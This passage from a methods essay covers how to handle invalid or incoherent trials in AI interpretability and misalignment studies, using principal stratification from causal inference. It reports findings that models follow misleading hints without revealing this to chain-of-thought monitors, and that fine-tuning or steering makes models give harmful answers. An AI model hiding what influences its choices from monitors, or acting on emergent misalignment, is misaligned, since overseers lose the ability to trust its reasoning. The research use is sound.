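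Both measures can also get worse together. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B to reason much more briefly, its monitoring score on medical questions with misleading hints fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The total effect of one of those hints, a claim about what most colleagues believed, rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so the model was following the hint more often while revealing less about it in its reasoning.

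In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) report both switch rates and detection rates. They gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark against the option each model had preferred. The models switched in 31 to 53 per cent of cases, and a monitor detected the remark's influence in an average of 16 per cent of those switches. No model's detection rate exceeded 40 per cent, so every model changed its choice undetected in at least 18 per cent of all cases. An instruction to focus on practical factors such as price and timing cut average detection to 5 per cent but barely reduced switching, so more choices changed undetected.

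## Dropping trials judged invalid

Researchers also drop trials in which something seems to have gone wrong. They can always add trials with unchanged answers back to the denominator, but an invalid trial may have no score to include. The score may be unmeasured, meaning it exists but the researcher doesn't have it, or undefined, meaning there is nothing to measure.

### Three reasons to call a trial invalid

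| Reason | Known | Unmeasured | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can score the output | The patch led to an unusable output | The answer the model would have reached with a higher length limit | How well aligned a string of repeated symbols is |
| The intervention failed its own check | The result of attempting the intervention | The result of a stronger attempt that passes the check | The result of success on an input where no attempt can succeed |
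| The patched activation is unlike any the model normally produces | The output that followed | Whether the model's usual mechanism would give the same output | What the model normally does with an activation that no input produces |

A cut-off answer is the easiest to recover. If the researcher raises the length limit and reruns the trial with the same random seed, the output repeats the same text and then continues. An answer in an unexpected format may need only a better parser. Sometimes the problem is the language model that judges the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sets an answer aside if the judge gives a combined probability below 25 per cent to the valid scores and the refusal label. The paper reports these answers separately, and a different judge might be able to score them.

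No judge could say how well aligned gibberish is, but a judge asked whether the model gave a coherent harmful answer can answer no for gibberish.

A model's output is often still readable when an intervention fails its check. Suppose a researcher adds a vector that should make a model treat the user as a child, and a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) detects no change. The answer still shows the effect of adding the vector, but not how the model would have answered if it had treated the user as a child.

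### Coherence filters in research on emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning (further training) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a protocol in which a judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The original misalignment rates were 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48.

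*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for the coherence threshold, which is to avoid counting gibberish and refusals as harmful. That is a good reason to leave them out of the numerator, but they can still be included in the denominator. Studies differ on whether they include them there.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, remove them from both. In most of their experiments on models trained on insecure code, they first drop answers that consist of code, then those with a coherence score of 50 or less, and finally those to which the alignment judge gave no number. In one set of tests they raised the coherence threshold to 99. Their usual threshold differs slightly from the one Nadaf describes, which keeps answers that score exactly 50. This could matter because judges give some scores more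 often than others. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, and the coherence instructions that Dubiński and colleagues print give 50 as the score for a rambling answer.

The alignment judge labels clear refusals instead of scoring them, so this procedure drops refusals too. Suppose a model gives 5 misaligned answers, 45 aligned answers and 50 refusals. After further training it stops refusing and gives 10 misaligned and 90 aligned answers. With refusals dropped, the misalignment rate is 10 per cent both times, although the number of misaligned answers has doubled. Domingues and colleagues avoid this by keeping refusals in the denominator where refusing is the right response, as with requests for dangerous information. They drop refusals only for behaviours such as hallucination, where they need an answer to compare with the facts.

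For *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, researchers fine-tuned one model on unusual aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. They collected 1,200 answers from each model and reported how many passed the filter.

| Training data | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
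| Aesthetic preferences | 918 (76.5%) | 54 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 (86.6%) | 47 | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The difference between the models shrinks from 1.4 to 0.6 percentage points when the incoherent answers stay in the denominator. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is more misaligned, but more than half of the 1.4-point difference comes from filtering out those answers.

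*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) resamples any answer that is off-topic, garbled, a refusal or absurd. This gives every question the same weight, which can change the result considerably. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's answers to question A are valid and a tenth of those are misaligned, while only 10 per cent of its answers to question B are valid and half of those are misaligned. A researcher who collects 100 answers to each question and drops the invalid ones is left with 100 valid answers, of which 14, or 14 per cent, are misaligned. Resampling until both questions have 100 valid answers gives 30 per cent. Dividing the original 14 misaligned answers by all 200 collected gives 7 per cent.

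Even with resampling, the misalignment score describes only valid answers, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues acknowledge that absurd answers and inappropriate refusals can be side effects of the misalignment they want to measure. In their experiments, models trained on subtly wrong advice scored slightly higher for misalignment than models trained on obviously wrong advice. Resampling could explain part of this difference, because the models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, which the researchers replaced.

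### When steering makes a model incoherent

If an intervention changes how often a model is coherent, dropping incoherent answers selects trials by an effect of the intervention. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured how large this change can be. They built a steering vector by subtracting Qwen3.5-27B's activations from those of a copy fine-tuned on insecure code. They then added the vector to the original model at several strengths and gave the model 313 harmful requests. An answer could count as harmful only if its coherence score was above 50, but incoherent answers still counted toward the total. The last column below shows the result of dropping them.

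| Steering strength | Coherent answers | Coherent and harmful | Share of all 313 | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At strength 2.5, 117 answers (37.4 per cent) were coherent and harmful. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the fall to 12.8 per cent at strength 3 as a partial return to safe behaviour, and their counts support the warning. Only 63 prompts got a coherent answer at strength 3, so at least 54 of the 117 prompts that got a coherent harmful answer at strength 2.5 got an incoherent one at strength 3. One output at strength 3 began with the same formatting marker four times.

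The 63.5 per cent figure is no more reliable as an estimate for all the prompts. It covers only the fifth of prompts where the model could still form an answer, and these may differ from the rest.

Steering doesn't always damage coherence. In a control experiment, Cao and colleagues derived a vector from a model trained on secure code and added it at strength 3, though in later layers. All 313 answers were coherent and none was harmful. The absence of harmful answers here is good evidence that the vector didn't induce misalignment, whereas their absence at strength 5 is almost no evidence about the model's willingness to help with harmful requests.

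An intervention can also raise coherence. Nadaf removed a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero while average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so lost coherence can't explain the drop in misaligned answers.

Some researchers limit the problem by controlling the strength of the intervention. When steering, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used the greatest strength at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were off-topic or garbled. Replacing those answers can't change the misalignment rate by more than 10 percentage points, but they also replaced refusals and absurd answers, which the 10 per cent limit doesn't cover. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods after adjusting each to an average coherence score of 80. This prevents a method from scoring well by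 making the text incoherent, but two methods with the same average may still garble the answers to different prompts.

### Activations the model never produces

A patch can produce a readable answer while putting the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call the resulting activations divergent. They tested three common methods on language models:

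- adding the average difference between two kinds of activation;
- rebuilding an activation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features;
- swapping selected directions between runs, using a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) that learns which directions to swap.

The main measure, the Earth Mover's Distance, is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, patched activations were farther from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

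Divergence can arise even when every copied value comes from a natural activation. Suppose natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1. If two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

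Whether divergence from natural activations matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues regard it as harmless to a claim about a model's overall behaviour if adding the divergent part to natural activations never changes the output. The same divergence may still invalidate a claim about what happens in an intermediate layer. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it changes behaviour only in contexts the researcher didn't test.

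One of the paper's examples is a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active, and otherwise to class B. Natural A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, but no natural input activates unit 3. There are two types of B input. The patch adds the average difference between A and B activations to the activations of both types, and the network then classifies both as A. The patch activates unit 1 for one type, but only unit 3 for the other. A researcher who recorded only the class would count both as successes.

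To test whether a divergence is harmless, Grant and colleagues propose estimating the closest normal version of the patched activation from similar natural ones. The researcher subtracts this estimate from the patched activation to get the abnormal part, then adds that part to many natural activations and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a set tolerance. The test is approximate and can miss effects that appear only in untested contexts.

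Their remedy is to change the intervention. While training DAS, they add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. It pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that already have the values the patch should create:

total loss = ε × counterfactual latent loss + behavioural loss

The behavioural loss rewards patches that produce the predicted output, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with only a version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. It also made the learned directions work better on classes left out of training. However, a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and the penalty works only for interventions that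 involve training, which excludes plain patching because it copies an activation unchanged.

A researcher could instead drop the divergent patches, but this may also select for certain inputs. In the disc example, it leaves only pairs of inputs with moderate values. If extreme values come from unusual prompts, the result applies only to ordinary prompts. In the example with three units, dropping the trials that activate unit 3 removes every B input of one type. The researcher would then conclude that the patch always works through a unit that class A normally uses, but this is true only for B inputs of the other type.

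A filter based on distance has the advantage over a coherence filter of not depending on the patched output, because the clean and source runs determine the patched activation. A filter on the unpatched run has the same advantage. But which pairs are divergent depends on the patch, so after filtering by distance, two patches may be compared on different inputs.

### People who fail a manipulation check

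In social science, the closest equivalent to a failed intervention is a failed manipulation check, such as when constituents don't remember a letter that a politician sent them. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped people who failed such a check or a similar one.

They prove that, if the treatment doesn't affect whether anyone passes, dropping those who fail gives the correct average effect for people who would pass in every condition. (The equivalent quantity in medical trials is the survivor average causal effect.) If the pass rates differ between conditions by more than chance, the treatment must have affected who passes. But equal pass rates don't prove that it had no such effect. Their counterexample has three groups of equal size and a choice of treatment that makes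 no difference to anyone's outcome:

| Group | Outcome under either treatment | Passes under treatment 1 | Passes under treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Yes |
| B | 0 | Yes | No |
| C | 0 | Yes | Yes |

A third of the participants fail under each treatment. Those who pass come from groups B and C under treatment 1, with an average outcome of 0, and from groups A and C under treatment 2, with an average of 0.5. Dropping the failures therefore makes the treatments appear to differ by 0.5 when there is no real difference between their effects.

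Aronow and colleagues also repeated a 2013 survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino about a strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear laboratory. Participants read that nuclear weapons would be 90 per cent effective and that conventional weapons would be either 90, 70 or 45 per cent effective. They then had to say whether nuclear weapons would be equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. Press, Sagan and Valentino dropped everyone who chose the wrong description, and found that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily with its advantage in effectiveness.

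The new study kept data from all 2,730 participants. When Aronow and colleagues dropped those who failed the check, they found the same steady rise in support, but when they included everyone, support was practically the same at 70 as at 45 per cent. The check had removed some people who read the 70 per cent version because they thought the nuclear advantage was large. Excluding them had weakened the original study's main conclusion, that Americans have little aversion to using nuclear weapons when they offer a military advantage.

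The data also showed that equal failure rates do not rule out bias. When both weapons were 90 per cent effective, 6.4 per cent of participants failed. When conventional weapons were 45 per cent effective, 7.5 per cent failed, a statistically indistinguishable rate. But women made up 24.9 per cent of those who failed in one version and 63.7 per cent in the other.

Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, describes an experiment in which dropping participants who failed the check favoured a hypothesis that was probably false. Participants read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then had to say which it described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy, so dropping those who answered wrongly would tend to leave more pessimists in the decline group and more optimists in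 the prosperity group. Any difference between pessimists and optimists could then look like an effect of the story.

A test of a steering vector can have the same flaw. If a researcher keeps only the steered outputs that mention the intended topic, the retained prompts will include those where the model would have mentioned it without steering.

Checks made before the treatment are an exception, because the treatment can't affect them. Aronow and colleagues accept dropping people who fail an attention test at the start, although the results then apply only to attentive people. The equivalent in a patching experiment is to test on the unpatched run whether a probe can read the activation or a parser can read the answer, and to exclude failing inputs from every condition.

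### Drop, count as failures or report separately

There are three common ways to handle outputs that can't be scored. For the model steered at strength 3, they give very different results:

| Method | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incoherent answers | 63% harmful | To describe all prompts: the incoherent answers would have been harmful at the same rate as the coherent ones |
| Count them as failures to give a harmful answer | 13% harmful | An incoherent answer is equivalent to a coherent harmless one |
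| Report them separately | 13% coherent and harmful, 7% coherent and harmless, 80% incoherent | The judge can tell coherent answers from incoherent ones |

Dropping trials judged invalid is reasonable if the question is only about coherent answers under one condition. Comparing conditions also requires the prompts left in each to be similar, and the manipulation checks show that these prompts can differ even when the conditions keep similar shares of their trials.

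Counting invalid outputs as failures suits practical questions, such as how often a user would receive a usable harmful answer. It is also cautious in a test of ability, because it can only lower the model's score. In a safety test, however, it makes the model look safer, because invalid outputs count as not harmful. Steering that turned every answer into gibberish would produce a misalignment rate of zero.

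The rule can also change the size of a selection gap, as it did slightly when Pan and Pan counted missing answers as non-compliant. For mechanism shares, it has the same effect as keeping unaffected trials in the denominator.

Reporting invalid outputs separately requires the fewest assumptions. Every prompt counts in every condition, so a change in any of the three shares is an effect of the intervention on the same set of prompts. Readers can also calculate the other two results from these shares. However, the method doesn't produce a single score for ranking models, and it still depends on where the researcher sets the coherence threshold. The shares also don't show which prompts moved from one group to another. Researchers who run every prompt under every condition can count these moves and report, for example, how many incoherent answers replaced refusals and how many replaced harmful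 answers.

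## Comparing only inputs that stay valid in every condition

An intervention that makes harmful outputs rarer and invalid ones more common may have made some answers harmless, or it may only have made harmful answers unreadable. To find out which, a researcher needs prompts whose outputs can be scored both with and without the intervention. Biostatisticians faced the same problem in trials where some patients die before their outcomes can be measured.

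### Patients who die before the measurement

*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) considers a randomised trial of a new drug's effect on quality of life, in which some patients die before the assessment. These patients have no quality of life to measure. Comparing only the survivors can mislead, because the drug may affect who survives. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) explains that if the drug keeps frail patients alive, the survivors who took it will be frailer on average, and the drug will look worse than it is.

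Wang, Zhou and Richardson (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, trace the standard solution to Robins, who proposed in 1986 to estimate the effect only among people who would survive under either condition. Frangakis and Rubin later developed this idea into a general method, principal stratification, which sorts people by what would happen to them under every condition compared. Two conditions give four principal strata:

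| Survives with treatment | Survives without it | Name in medicine | Equivalent input in a patching study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Always-survivor | Always valid |
| Yes | No | Protected | Valid only with the patch |
| No | Yes | Harmed | Valid only without the patch |
| No | No | Doomed | Never valid |

Treatment can't change a patient's stratum, because the stratum is defined by whether the patient would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it. The stratum is therefore a pre-treatment characteristic, like age or sex. Only always-survivors have a quality of life under both conditions, so the drug's effect on quality of life exists only for them.

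For a patching study, let V(1) be 1 if an input's output is valid with the patch and V(0) be 1 if it is valid without the patch. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be the two scores. Then:

survivor average causal effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V(1) = 1 and V(0) = 1]

The condition after the vertical bar restricts the average to always-valid inputs. A researcher who drops the invalid outputs from each condition separately gets a net treatment difference instead, in this case the difference among valid outputs:

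difference among valid outputs = E[Y(1) | V(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | V(0) = 1]

The first average here includes inputs that are valid only with the patch, and the second includes inputs that are valid only without it.

Economists have the same problem with wages, which exist only for people with jobs. Ding describes two approaches to it. Heckman's 1979 model treats unemployed people's wages as missing values, while Zhang and Rubin argued in 2003 for estimating a treatment's effect on people who would be employed with or without the treatment. For model outputs, treating the score as missing makes sense when an answer was cut off at the length limit, but comparing only inputs that stay valid in every condition makes more sense when the output is gibberish.

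Researchers running a medical trial can't list all the always-survivors. Ding's textbook uses data from a trial in which patients with acute lung injury received either small or traditional volumes of air from a ventilator. Of the 431 patients given small volumes, 322 survived, as did 277 of the 429 given traditional volumes. Suppose no patient who would survive on traditional volumes would die on small ones. This is monotonicity, with the treatment preventing deaths instead of causing them. Everyone who survived on traditional volumes is then an always-survivor, so this stratum makes up an estimated 64.6 per cent of patients. Another 25.3 per cent would die either way, and small volumes save the remaining 10.1 per cent. But the 322 survivors include both always-survivors and patients saved by the small volumes, and researchers can't tell from the data which are which.

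### A patch that only destroys outputs

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 harmful requests, once without a patch and once with it.

| | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful outputs | 36 | 12 |
| Harmful share of valid outputs | 40% | 20% |

The patch seems to halve the rate of harmful answers. But every prompt ran in both conditions, so the researcher can sort the prompts into strata:

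| Stratum | Prompts | Harmful without the patch | Harmful with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always valid | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Valid only without the patch | 30 | 24 | No score |
| Valid only with the patch | 0 | – | – |
| Never valid | 10 | No score | No score |

The same 12 of the 60 always-valid prompts get a harmful answer in both conditions, so the survivor average causal effect is 12/60 − 12/60, or zero. The patch made 30 outputs invalid, 24 of which would otherwise have been harmful, but it didn't turn any harmful answer into a harmless one. The totals in the first table are compatible with a range of effects, so they can't establish by themselves that the effect is zero.

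When no input is valid only with the patch, the apparent effect is the sum of two parts:

difference among valid outputs = survivor average causal effect + (U₁ − U₂)

In this example, the harmful rate without the patch is 20 per cent among prompts that are valid in every condition (U₁) and 40 per cent among all prompts that are valid without the patch (U₂). The whole 20-point fall therefore comes from counting different prompts.

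A developer might still accept the patch as a crude safety filter, since it destroyed 24 of the 36 harmful outputs (67 per cent) but only 6 of the 54 harmless ones (11 per cent). The difference suggests that the patched component is related to harmful requests, but not that it determines whether the model answers them harmfully or harmlessly.

In other cases, comparing only always-valid prompts confirms an effect. In the steering experiment by Cao and colleagues, all 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3, so the always-valid prompts for these two strengths are those 63. At strength 3, 40 of them got harmful answers. At strength 1, at most one did, because there was only one harmful answer across all 313 prompts. Raising the strength from 1 to 3 therefore increased the harmful rate by 62 or 63 percentage points among these prompts, which shows that steering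 changed answers on at least this fifth of the prompts.

### Running both conditions

If outputs are deterministic, a researcher can find the strata by running every input in every condition, recording whether each output is valid, and counting the inputs with each combination of results. This produces a list of the inputs that are valid in every condition. By contrast, researchers can learn from a randomised trial how many people survive under each treatment, but not how many would survive under both (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026, *Identification multiplicity across study designs*).

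The researcher can also check monotonicity instead of assuming it. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* has to assume that telecare never reduces an older person's chance of survival. In a patching study, the researcher can test the assumption directly by counting the inputs that are valid only with the patch. Monotonicity can easily fail. When Nadaf removed a set of directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning, average coherence rose, so some prompts may have got a coherent answer only with the intervention.

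The list of inputs that stay valid in every condition is still needed when the conditions have equal rates of validity. In the counterexample by Aronow and colleagues, only one of the three groups passed the check under both treatments. Its outcome was 0 under both, so comparing outcomes only within that group gives the correct effect of zero.

The list is only as reliable as the rule for validity. If a language model judges coherence and its scores vary between calls, a prompt near the threshold can change stratum even though the output hasn't changed. The researcher can store one judgement per output and rerun a sample of the judgements to see how often they differ.

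Stratification works differently when an intervention fails its check but the output remains readable, because scores then exist in every stratum. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes*, discuss a kidney cancer trial in which many patients stopped their assigned treatment. They focus on patients who would have continued either treatment, because this group says most about how well the drugs work. But the effect of being assigned one treatment instead of the other exists for everybody:

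overall effect = sum over strata of (fraction in the stratum × average effect in the stratum)

Suppose a researcher compares two steering vectors, and a probe detects the intended change under both vectors for 60 per cent of inputs. If the vectors' effects differ by 10 points on those inputs and not at all on the others, the overall difference is 6 points. The researcher can report both the 6-point difference across all attempted inputs and the 10-point difference on inputs where both interventions worked.

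### When the model samples its answers

If a model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can give a valid output in some runs and gibberish in others. Suppose a prompt's output is valid in 90 per cent of runs without a patch and 60 per cent of runs with it. Repeated sampling can estimate these two rates precisely, but not how often the same run would have been valid in both conditions, because that depends on what counts as "the same run".

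A sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Imagine for simplicity that a single random number *u* between 0 and 1 decides whether an output is valid, and that the unpatched output is valid when *u* is below 0.9. The patched run could use *u* in several ways:

| Patched output is valid when | Valid in both | Only without the patch | Only with the patch | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* is below 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
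| a fresh random number is below 0.6 | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
| *u* is above 0.4 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

Every row has the same validity rates, 90 and 60 per cent, so separate samples can't distinguish between them. Yet the always-valid share ranges from 50 to 60 per cent, and monotonicity holds only in the first row. The range follows from a general inequality that Ding gives for any two events with known probabilities:

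max(0, p₁ + p₀ − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p₁, p₀)

Wang, Zhou and Richardson treat the link between the two conditions as an unknown quantity, ρ:

ρ = (probability of both − p₁ × p₀) / (min(p₁, p₀) − p₁ × p₀)

ρ is 1 in the first row of the table, 0 in the second and −0.67 in the third. Wang, Zhou and Richardson consider it reasonable in many medical studies to assume that ρ lies between 0 and 1, meaning that people who would survive under one condition are at least as likely as others to survive under the other. ρ is an unknown fact about patients, but with a language model the researcher sets it by deciding how the two runs share random numbers.

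One established way to share random numbers between the two runs is the Gumbel-max method. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's logit, then picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token its usual probability. Reusing the numbers in the patched run produces a counterfactual token, the one the patched model would have chosen given the same random draws. The choice can switch only to a token whose probability the patch multiplied by a larger factor than the original token's. This is a sensible property, but other ways of sharing random numbers also give every token the correct probability and can lead to different strata. The link between the runs also becomes harder to interpret as the text gets longer, because once they have chosen different tokens, they continue from different texts and the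 same random numbers apply to different choices.

A researcher can fix the sampler and the random seed, treat them as part of the input, and list the combinations of prompt and seed that stay valid in every condition. The result is exact for that sampler, but a different sampler could give a different result. Switching to deterministic output avoids this problem if the claim is also about deterministic output.

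Researchers can also select prompts by their validity rates. If a prompt's output is valid in at least 95 per cent of runs under each condition, then by the inequality above at least 90 per cent of runs are valid in both, however the runs share random numbers. The result for such prompts can therefore depend only slightly on the sampler. However, confirming a rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 runs per condition, even if every output is valid. Researchers should also select prompts on one set of runs and score them on another, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did in their tests with hints.

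### Many patch sites

Patching studies often compare dozens of sites, and an input is always valid only if its output can be scored at every site. Suppose there are 20 sites, and each patch independently invalidates 5 per cent of inputs. Of 1,000 inputs, 950 are valid at any one site, but only about 358 (1,000 × 0.95²⁰) are valid at all 20.

The number of inputs that remain depends on how much the failures overlap. If the same 50 inputs fail at every site, 950 remain, whereas none remain if a different 50 fail at each site. Some prompts are probably fragile under many patches, which would leave more than 358 inputs, but those inputs would be unusually robust.

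The common set also depends on which sites the study includes. If the researcher adds a twenty-first site that independently invalidates half the inputs, the set shrinks to about 179. The comparison between the first 20 sites could then change, even though those sites are the same as before. Two studies of the same model and prompts could rank the same components differently because one also tested a more destructive patch.

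Comparing two sites at a time keeps more inputs, about 90 per cent in this example, but each pair then has its own set of inputs, so the comparisons can contradict each other. Below, 1 means that the output matches the mechanism of interest, and the three groups are the same size.

| Inputs | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | Invalid |
| Group 2 | Invalid | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | Invalid | 1 |

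When each pair of sites is compared only on inputs valid at both, site A has a larger effect than site B, B has a larger effect than C, and C has a larger effect than A. No input is valid at all three sites, so the data can't rank them by their effect on always-valid inputs.

Gentler patches help more than any choice of analysis. If each of the 20 sites invalidated only 1 per cent of inputs, about 82 per cent would stay valid at all of them. Destructive patches can leave almost nothing to compare, even with only two conditions. Cao and colleagues got only four coherent answers at strength 5, so at most four of the 313 prompts can be valid at both strength 5 and any other strength.

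### Objections from causal inference

Principal stratification is controversial among statisticians, and Zhou and colleagues decline to take a side. Some objections concern what researchers can know about patients, and these are much weaker when the subject is a language model. Others concern the purpose of the comparison.

*Imagine a Can Opener* (Dawid and Didelez, 2012) argues that a stratum is real only if something that could in principle be measured before the treatment fully determines how a person would respond to each option. An economist's perfectly consistent agent would meet this condition, but a psychologist's subjects would not, since they often say they will do one thing and then do another. A model with deterministic output meets it because the prompt, weights and settings determine every output, while a model that samples is more like the psychologist's subjects unless the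 researcher also fixes the sampler and the seed.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that estimating effects in these strata requires assumptions about how outcomes under different treatments are related, and no real experiment could prove those assumptions false. A researcher who runs both conditions needs them only if the study gave each condition different prompts or saved only the totals.

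In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised another problem with the example of an HIV vaccine. The vaccine's effect on viral load exists only for people who would become infected with or without it. Researchers don't know who these people are, and won't know in the next population either. Devan Mehrotra, who had used principal stratification for the main analysis of a vaccine trial, defended the method against the suggestion that researchers should simply avoid it. In a patching study, researchers can identify the always-valid prompts among those they test by running each one in every condition, but they have to do the same for any new prompt to find out whether it is always valid.

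Which inputs are always valid can also depend on the experiment's settings. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, observes that people who comply with a treatment during a study may not do so outside it. Similarly, a prompt that is always valid at one patch strength, length limit or coherence threshold may not be at another. In studies where some patients stop treatment, researchers must decide how early a patient has to stop to count. Zhou and colleagues recommend trying several cut-offs, because the choice can substantially change the strata. With saved outputs and coherence scores, trying several coherence thresholds takes almost no extra work.

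The most serious difficulty is that always-valid inputs may not be the ones that matter. Joffe (2011) concludes in *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition* that when death prevents measurement, the usual effect among always-survivors is of little practical value by itself. Dawid and Didelez add that doctors can't identify always-survivors when they have to choose a treatment. Being able to list the strata doesn't fully answer these objections. In the 100-prompt example, the model gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of the prompts in the destroyed group and 20 per cent of the always-valid prompts. Restricting the analysis to always-valid prompts leaves out 24 of the 36 prompts that led to harmful answers.

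Whether that matters depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a patch changes the content of answers, the always-valid prompts provide a fair test, though only for prompts like them. If a developer wants to know how many harmful answers users will receive, all 100 prompts count, and the number falls from 36 to 12. But if the developer falls back on the unpatched model whenever the patched output is unreadable, users get 60 patched answers, 12 of them harmful, and 30 unpatched ones, 24 of them harmful. The total is 36 harmful answers, the same as without the patch.

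Pearl accepts that the effect among always-survivors can be the right one to study when patients die. He objects to researchers choosing a question because the method can answer it. His main example is direct effects, such as the effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education other than through the father's education. Principal stratification can estimate this effect only for families in which the income didn't affect the father's education, and those may be few or unusual. Pearl cites VanderWeele, who concluded in 2008 that the usefulness of such effects isn't always clear.

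Interpretability researchers often want to measure direct effects, such as whether one attention head influences the answer other than through a second head. They can patch the first head while holding the second at its original value, as Zhang and colleagues did when they fixed the steering signal in the Mary and John task. This measures the direct effect on every input whose output remains valid, so researchers don't need to search for inputs on which the first head happens to leave the second unchanged.

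### Splitting the intervention

Separable effects offer another way to study a treatment when some subjects die before the outcome can be measured. The treatment is divided into parts that work in different ways. Suppose a drug contains one ingredient that protects memory and another that sometimes causes fatal heart failure. A trial of the first ingredient alone could measure its effect on memory without changing who survives.

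For a patch, the parts might be two components of the vector that the researcher adds to an activation. One, the content part, should change what the model says, and the other, the damage part, makes some outputs unreadable. Let c and d be 1 when the content part and the damage part are present and 0 when they are absent. If the content part never changes which outputs are valid, validity depends only on d, and the effect of the content part is:

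conditional separable effect = E[Y(c = 1, d) − Y(c = 0, d) | V(d) = 1]

Both averages now cover the same inputs. Suppose the patch in the 100-prompt example splits in this way, and the researcher runs all four combinations:

| Parts of the patch | Valid outputs | Harmful outputs | Harmful share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 36 | 40% |
| Content part only | 90 | 21 | 23% |
| Damage part only | 60 | 12 | 20% |
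| Both | 60 | 12 | 20% |

Without the damage part, the content part lowers the harmful rate by 17 points among 90 prompts. When the damage part is included, the content part has no effect on the 60 prompts that remain valid. The full patch looked as if it could only destroy outputs because the content part works on exactly the prompts whose outputs the damage part makes unreadable. Comparing only prompts that stay valid in every condition could not have shown this, because that comparison excludes the prompts where the content part works.

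*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* contrasts the two approaches on whether experiments can test their assumptions. Experiments can in principle test the assumptions behind separable effects, although in medicine this may require a drug that nobody has made. Adding only one part of a vector to an activation is much easier. The researcher can then check that adding the content part doesn't change which outputs are valid, with or without the damage part.

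Finding a suitable split is hard. A vector can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways, and there may be no split in which one part changes the content without affecting validity. If the content part alone invalidates some outputs, the original problem returns on a smaller scale. Each part alone could also push the activation into a state that the model never reaches by itself, even if the whole patch does not. A 17-point effect of the content part would be evidence about that part, which is a different intervention from the patch the researcher set out to study.

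## Bounds, reweighting and sensitivity analysis

When possible, rerunning the model and scoring every trial is better than using the methods below, because complete results leave nothing to estimate. But readers of a published study often have only its totals, and the developer may have since withdrawn the model. Researchers also can't score some outputs. In the arithmetic study, a program calculated the right answer to every edited problem, but Pan and Pan point out that most tasks in ordinary language have no such check.

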